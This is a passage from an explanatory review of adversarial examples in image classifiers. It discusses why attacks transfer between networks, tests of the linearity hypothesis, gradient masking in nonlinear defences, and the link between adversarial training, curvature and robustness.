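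Ilyas and colleagues tested their account by training five architectures on the relabelled images from their ResNet-50 experiment. The architectures that learned most from these perturbations, judged by their accuracy on ordinary test images, were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after normal training, as expected if transfer depends on learning the same patterns. But this is a correlation across five architectures, and an architecture could rank high on both measures because it computes its scores much as a ResNet-50 does.

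Superposition suggests a third version, in which models share the way they arrange overlapping features. In Stevinson and colleagues' synthetic networks, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as these arrangements became more alike.

Transfer between deep networks depends on how their outputs respond to the pixels, so it doesn't require "shared weights" inside the networks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that compute exactly the same function, although the second's internal representation is a rotated version of the first's. Any change to the input affects both equally. If an attacker instead changes the internal representation directly, the most effective change for one network shifts the other's score only cos θ times as much, where θ is the angle between the first network's output weights and a rotated copy of them. For a random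 rotation in 512 dimensions, cos θ has an average size of about 0.035.

They tested this with ten ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. They optimised a single pixel perturbation on 20 images of one class to make them look like another class to the network. It worked nearly as well on networks it was not made for, but perturbations of hidden layers mostly did not transfer. The smallest limit they set on the perturbations was 0.25 per value. A change that large would be plainly visible if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the result may not apply to imperceptible changes.

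### Transfer between current networks

Recent measurements suggest that similar gradients do not explain all transfer. *FlyHack* (2026) compared 50 models of the fly's visual system with six convolutional networks. Among convolutional networks of the same size, perturbations of a fixed size transferred at a rate of 0.50, yet the average cosine between the networks' input gradients was −0.08. If a network were nearly linear, a step along a gradient pointing slightly against its own would not raise its loss. The fly models had more similar gradients, with an average cosine of 0.14, but their perturbations transferred less often than those of the convolutional networks (0.15 against 0.29) when each perturbation was just large enough to fool its source model. There were only two convolutional networks of each size, and an average cosine can hide large differences between images.

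Adversarial training seems to make networks more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found almost no similarity in ordinary classifiers' sensitivity to perturbations, and attacks transferred weakly between them, whereas adversarially trained classifiers were sensitive in similar ways even when their architectures differed, and simple PGD attacks transferred well among them. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) likewise found that perturbations made on adversarially trained models fool a wider range of models, and attributed this to the adversarially trained models' reliance on visible parts of objects.

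This fits the view that transfer depends on shared features, but it changes which features matter most. Ilyas and colleagues emphasised fragile patterns that people cannot recognise, and adversarially trained networks have largely lost those. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a way to reconcile the findings by arguing that fragile features rest on the same patterns as robust ones. It uses this idea to construct targeted examples that transfer.

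Targeted transfer remains difficult between modern architectures. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), an existing attack made three transformer-based networks give the chosen wrong answer only 0.6% to 2.8% of the time on average, depending on the setting. The improved attack raised these figures to 1.0% and 7.7%. Two of the transformers were much harder to fool than the third, for unknown reasons.

Whether an adversarial example transfers between models can depend on their training as well as their design. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended more on whether two detectors had the same underlying network with one attack, and more on whether they had the same pretraining and training data with another. A hypothesis based on a single linear classifier does not predict this difference between attacks. The study did not measure gradients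 or internal representations, so it cannot show what the detectors share internally.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

An experiment could test the 2014 hypothesis by splitting perturbations into two parts. Researchers would train two deep networks and a linear classifier on the same images, make perturbations for the first network, and separate each one into a component in the space spanned by the linear classifier's template differences and a remainder. They would scale both parts to the same length and test them on the second network, with random noise of that length as a baseline. If the hypothesis is right, the template component should cause most of the errors, and the second network should choose the same wrong class as the linear classifier. If the remainder transfers just as well, the resemblance to a linear classifier is not the reason for transfer.

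Researchers could test the shared-features account by planting a faint pattern in the training images that predicts the label but that no linear classifier can use, as Tramèr and colleagues did with two pixels. They would train networks of several architectures on images with the pattern, and others on images without it. A perturbation that reverses the pattern should fool every network that learned it, whatever its architecture, and none of the others. Changing the width of the networks while keeping the data the same would test the superposition account. If two networks have learned the pattern equally well but transfer between them still depends on how their features overlap, shared features alone can't explain transfer.

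## Would a less linear model be harder to fool?

If near-linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples, less linear models should be harder to fool than more linear ones. Researchers have made models both more and less linear, and the results mostly contradict this prediction. Several strongly nonlinear models resisted attacks only because the attacks relied on misleading gradients, and effective adversarial training tends to make networks more linear.

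### RBF networks and low confidence

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a radial basis function (RBF) network, in which each unit responds to how close the input is to a centre μ:

exp(−(x − μ)ᵀB(x − μ))

The output is 1 at the centre and approaches zero far from it. The matrix B sets how quickly the output falls in each direction.

The fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25 made a shallow RBF network misclassify 55.4% of MNIST digits, compared with 99.9% for softmax regression and 89.4% for the maxout network. The RBF network's average confidence was 1.2% in its wrong answers and 60.6% on unaltered digits, and it made no confident errors on pure noise. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" to such attacks because of this low confidence when fooled.

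The RBF network's low confidence on its mistakes doesn't make it robust, because people can read the altered digits and a robust classifier should read them too. Low confidence helps only if the system is allowed to decline to answer, and an attacker can then make it decline on digits it would otherwise have read correctly. The 1.2% figure is also possible only because the RBF outputs need not add up to 1. In a softmax over ten classes, the winning class always has a probability of at least 10%.

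The attack also tends to lower the network's confidence, because it can raise the loss just by moving a digit away from the centre for its own class. A confident mistake would require moving the digit close to another class's centre. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) builds on this property by giving deep networks an RBF output layer and a threshold for rejecting inputs. It reports resistance to several attacks with slightly worse classification, but this resistance comes partly from rejecting inputs rather than classifying them correctly.

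RBF units generalise poorly because they respond only to inputs near one point, and a digit that moves or changes shape may no longer be close to it. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore tried deeper RBF networks and other models with quadratic units. Every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist the attack had a high error rate even on its training images. This is probably because the slope of an RBF unit is almost zero far from its centre. Where the exponent is −9, the exponential's slope is only about 0.0001, so the gradient is too small to move a badly placed unit much during training.

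### Do strongly nonlinear units survive stronger attacks?

To test the 2014 conjecture further, de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, designed a unit with the output

exp(−maxᵢ (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²)

The wᵢ are the coordinates of the centre, and the scaling factors uᵢ determine how much each input matters. Only the input with the largest scaled distance affects the output, so small changes to many inputs cannot add up within a unit. The output changes by at most √(2/e) (about 0.86) times the largest scaling factor per unit of ε, however many inputs there are. (De Alfaro prints the square of this expression.) For a ReLU unit, the corresponding limit is ‖w‖₁.

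On MNIST, he compared networks of the same size with an L∞ limit of 0.3. None had undergone adversarial training. Their accuracy was:

| Attack | ReLU | Sigmoid | De Alfaro's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| One gradient sign step | 2.0% | 0.7% | 94.9% |
| Ten gradient sign steps | 0.06% | 0.1% | 93.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 random starts | 67.4% | 38.8% | 93.3% |

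The PGD results show that this version of the attack was weak. PGD could have reached any image that the one-step attack produced, so an effective search would have left the ReLU network with at most about 2% accuracy. De Alfaro suggests that PGD did worse because it followed the gradient itself instead of its sign, and so concentrated its changes on the pixels with the largest gradients. The problem is worse for his own units, because a maximum passes a gradient to only one input at a time. The 93.3% is therefore an upper limit on the network's robustness, which could be much lower.

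The same property made the units hard to train. With true gradients, a network of this size reached only 86.4% accuracy on ordinary digits. De Alfaro raised this to 96.8% by training with "pseudogradients". These replace the exponential's vanishing slope with 1/√(1 + z), where −z is the exponent, and pass some of the signal to inputs close to the maximum. At z = 9, the replacement slope is 0.32 instead of 0.0001. An attacker could also use pseudogradients to search for adversarial examples, which would be a fairer test than following the true gradient. *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) develops similar units and also trains them with pseudogradients.

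Another approach keeps familiar units but pushes them into the flat parts of their response curves. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, reported that these saturated networks resisted the fast gradient sign method and iterative attacks. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that this result seemed to support the linear explanation.

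But Brendel and Bethge's *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) showed that the attacks had failed for numerical reasons. A sigmoid unit with an input of 20 has a slope of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but in 32-bit arithmetic its output rounds to exactly 1 and its computed slope is 0, so the attacker gets no direction to follow. The fast gradient sign method easily fooled the saturated networks after a simple change made the gradient estimates more stable.

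The same problem affects a more recent defence. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, researchers at Peking University put a fixed nonlinear filter, modelled on the retina, in front of ordinary image networks. After training on noisy images, a ResNet50 with this filter was 75.7% accurate under the one-step attack and 83.1% under PGD. When an iterative attack like PGD does worse than a one-step attack, the gradients are usually misleading. When the researchers rewrote the filter as a recurrent network and let the gradient pass through it, both attacks succeeded. They concluded that the filter probably masks the true gradient.

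### Adversarial training of logistic regression

Adversarial training changes a model's weights while leaving its form alone. For logistic regression, the loss under attack has an exact formula. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let M = y(w·x + b) be the signed margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. The ordinary loss is

log(1 + exp(−M))

As in any linear classifier, an attacker who may change each pixel by up to ε can lower this margin by ε‖w‖₁, whichever class the image belongs to. The worst-case loss is therefore

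log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

Goodfellow and colleagues print this formula with y multiplying the whole exponent, including the term ε‖w‖₁. That is correct for y = 1, but for y = −1 it reverses the sign of the penalty, so the attack appears to lower the loss. With a margin of 3 and ε‖w‖₁ = 5, the ordinary loss is 0.05 and the true worst-case loss is 2.13, but the printed formula gives 0.0003 for y = −1. This is evidently a slip, since they describe the penalty correctly in the surrounding text.

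Unlike L1 weight decay, adversarial training puts pressure on ‖w‖₁ that depends on the image. Its strength is the derivative of the worst-case loss with respect to ‖w‖₁, which is

ε / (1 + exp(M − ε‖w‖₁))

An image contributes ε/2 to the pressure when its margin equals the penalty, and less than 1% of ε when its margin exceeds the penalty by 5. If the classifier cannot achieve large margins, this pressure persists, and adversarial training worsens the fit to the training data.

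Adversarial training favours a large ratio M/‖w‖₁, which is the image's L∞ distance from the boundary, rather than small weights. Doubling all the weights and the bias doubles both the margin M and the penalty ε‖w‖₁, so once every margin exceeds the penalty, larger weights lower the adversarial loss further, whereas L1 decay would still push the weights down. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but L1 decay with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer kept the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed successful training but brought no benefit.

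### Adversarial training of deep networks

Deep networks have no such formula, so Goodfellow and colleagues approximated the worst case with the fast gradient sign method. They trained on the average of two losses:

½J(x) + ½J(x + ε·sign(∇J(x)))

Recomputing the perturbations throughout training kept them targeted at the current network. With this method, the maxout network's error rate under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In a larger network, the error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%.

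These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. Another of their results suggests that the test was too easy. Perturbations made for the ordinary network gave the adversarially trained network an error rate of 19.6%, slightly higher than the 17.9% from perturbations made for the trained network itself. An attacker who uses a network's own gradients should do at least as well as one who uses another network's, unless the gradients are misleading.

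The number of attack steps in training turned out to be crucial. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and an L∞ limit of 8/255, then tested it with a much stronger attack:

| PGD steps during training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under strong attack |
|---|---|---|
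| 1 | 84.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

To measure how nonlinear these networks were, they used the largest difference, within the attack's limit, between the actual loss and the loss that the gradient at the image predicts:

γ = max over r of |J(x + r) − J(x) − r·∇J(x)|

The networks that failed had γ around 10, while those trained with four or more steps had γ around 0.1, so the most nonlinear networks in this comparison had no robustness at all. Training against attacks of one or two steps had curved their loss in a way that made short gradient attacks fail, as in catastrophic overfitting.

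### Reducing curvature

Comparing a network before and after adversarial training leads to the same conclusion. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and trained it further on adversarial examples. They measured the curvature of its loss through the Hessian, the matrix describing how the input gradient changes with each pixel. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so the Hessian of each score is zero almost everywhere. The researchers therefore compared gradients a short distance apart, which captures the combined effect of many pieces.

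Adversarial training greatly reduced the curvature and made the decision boundaries flatter. It also reduced the advantage of attacks with many steps. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 4/255, the two networks' accuracy was:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient sign step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The network became harder to fool, but a simple attack now worked almost as well as a complex one, as we would expect if the network had become more linear.

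To find out whether low curvature was a cause of the robustness or only a by-product, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly. Their method, CURE, adds a multiple of

‖∇J(x + hz) − ∇J(x)‖²

to the loss, where z is the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1 and h is a small distance. It never asks the network to classify a perturbed image correctly. At a limit of 8/255, CURE raised a larger network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0% to 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. The robustness seems genuine, because accuracy fell only to 41.1% with 100 steps, and an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients left it at 44.5%.

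They concluded that "one needs to decrease the curvature (and not increase it)", which they described as surprising given the 2014 hypothesis. Qin and colleagues reached a similar result with a penalty on γ. In one comparison using only two gradient steps during training, adversarial training produced 0% accuracy under the strongest attack, while the penalty on γ alone produced 44.5%. When they also penalised the slope, their best CIFAR-10 network reached 52.8%, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training.

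On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, the combined penalty gave 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and took a fifth of the time. At 16/255, both methods gave about 6%. These tests covered only 1,000 images. Later work has used linearity mainly to improve adversarial training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises nonlinearity to prevent catastrophic overfitting, and *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) finds that activation functions with low curvature reduce another kind of overfitting.

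### Slope, margin and curvature

Linearity alone doesn't explain why a model is easy to fool, as an example with one input dimension shows. Suppose the gap between the correct class's score and its rival's is 1, and an attacker can move the input by a distance x of up to 0.5. The attack succeeds if the gap falls below zero.

| Gap after a move of x | Linear? | Steepest slope up to x = 0.5 | Gap at x = 0.5 |
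|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 4x | Yes | 4 | −1 |
| 1 − x | Yes | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 − 16x² | No | 16 | −3 |
| 1 − x² | No | 1 | 0.75 |

The attack fails on the two gentle functions and succeeds on the two steep ones, whether or not they are linear. If the slope never exceeds L within the attacker's limit ε, the gap can fall by at most Lε, so the attack fails whenever Lε is smaller than the original gap. For images and an L∞ limit, L is the largest L1 norm of the gap's gradient within that limit. For a given ε, only the ratio of slope to gap matters. Karpathy's classifiers were all exactly linear, yet strong regularisation made their fooling images noticeably different from the originals.

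The third function also shows how curvature can hide a weakness. Its slope is zero at the starting point, so a gradient attack has no direction to follow, even though a move of 0.25 would close the gap.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated how much harm curvature does when everything else stays the same. In one dimension, if the loss has slope g, must rise by c before the answer changes, and steepens at a constant rate ν, the distance to the boundary is

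(g/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

With g = c = 1, this distance is 1 for a straight line, 0.5 for ν = 4 and 0.33 for ν = 12. A network can therefore gain robustness by becoming more linear, provided that its slope does not increase. Curvature that flattens the loss would increase the distance, so the formula doesn't imply that every nonlinearity is harmful.

These experiments contradict the 2014 hypothesis less directly than they seem to, because they penalise nonlinearity in the loss, while the hypothesis is about the scores. Even an exactly linear classifier has a curved loss. For example, if logistic regression has a margin of 3 and an attack lowers it by 5, a linear estimate from the gradient gives a rise in loss of 0.24, but the loss actually rises by 2.08, a discrepancy of 1.84. If the weights let the attack lower the margin by only 0.5, the discrepancy is 0.007. A penalty on nonlinearity in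 the loss therefore also penalises scores that change steeply with the input. Qin and colleagues prove a related result for softmax: if γ is small, the slope of the loss must also be small, apart from an approximation error.

Some of the benefit of these penalties may therefore come from making the scores change less steeply with the input, rather than more linearly. The flatter decision boundaries are better evidence that robust networks are more linear, because a boundary depends only on the scores. Either way, the experiments contradict the prediction that a robust network has to be less linear, but not the narrower point that many small changes can add up to a large change in a score.

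### Training data that make networks more linear

In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) try to make networks more linear instead of less. They study "unlearnable" images, to which the owner adds a faint pattern so that networks trained on them perform badly on ordinary images. They design the patterns using only a linear classifier. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images altered this way classified 12.8% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 92.1% after normal training.

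Patterns that make training images unlearnable may work by making the network behave more like a linear classifier. Networks trained on images with these patterns are reportedly also more vulnerable to the fast gradient sign method. When half the training images carried the patterns, a perturbation of 1/255 lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 45.3%, compared with a fall from 87.7% to 59.7% for a network trained only on the remaining clean images. Seven other ways of making images unlearnable also increased the loss of accuracy.

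This result cannot show that linearity causes the drop in accuracy under the one-step attack, because Liu and colleagues use that drop as their measure of linearity. The measure can also rate a more curved model as more linear. The ResNet-18 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues was more curved before adversarial training than after it, yet it was also less accurate under the one-step attack before training.

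Steeper scores are another possible explanation. Liu and colleagues found that their patterns generally increased the singular values of the Jacobian, the matrix of all the scores' input gradients. Larger singular values let small changes to the image move the scores further, which would make the one-step attack more effective even if the network had not become more linear. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to measure how far the actual changes in the scores differ from the changes calculated from their gradients, and compare networks with equally steep gradients and equal margins.

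### How robust image classifiers have become

Robustness has improved considerably since these experiments. In 2019, the best CIFAR-10 network of Qin and colleagues was 52.8% accurate when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. At the same limit, the most robust of the 18 networks that Salvatore and colleagues studied in 2026 was 71.1% accurate. On ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 47.0% in 2019 to 59.8% for the most robust network that Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir attacked in 2024. These comparisons are approximate because the attacks and test images differ. Even the 71.1% network still gets more than a quarter of the photographs wrong under attack.
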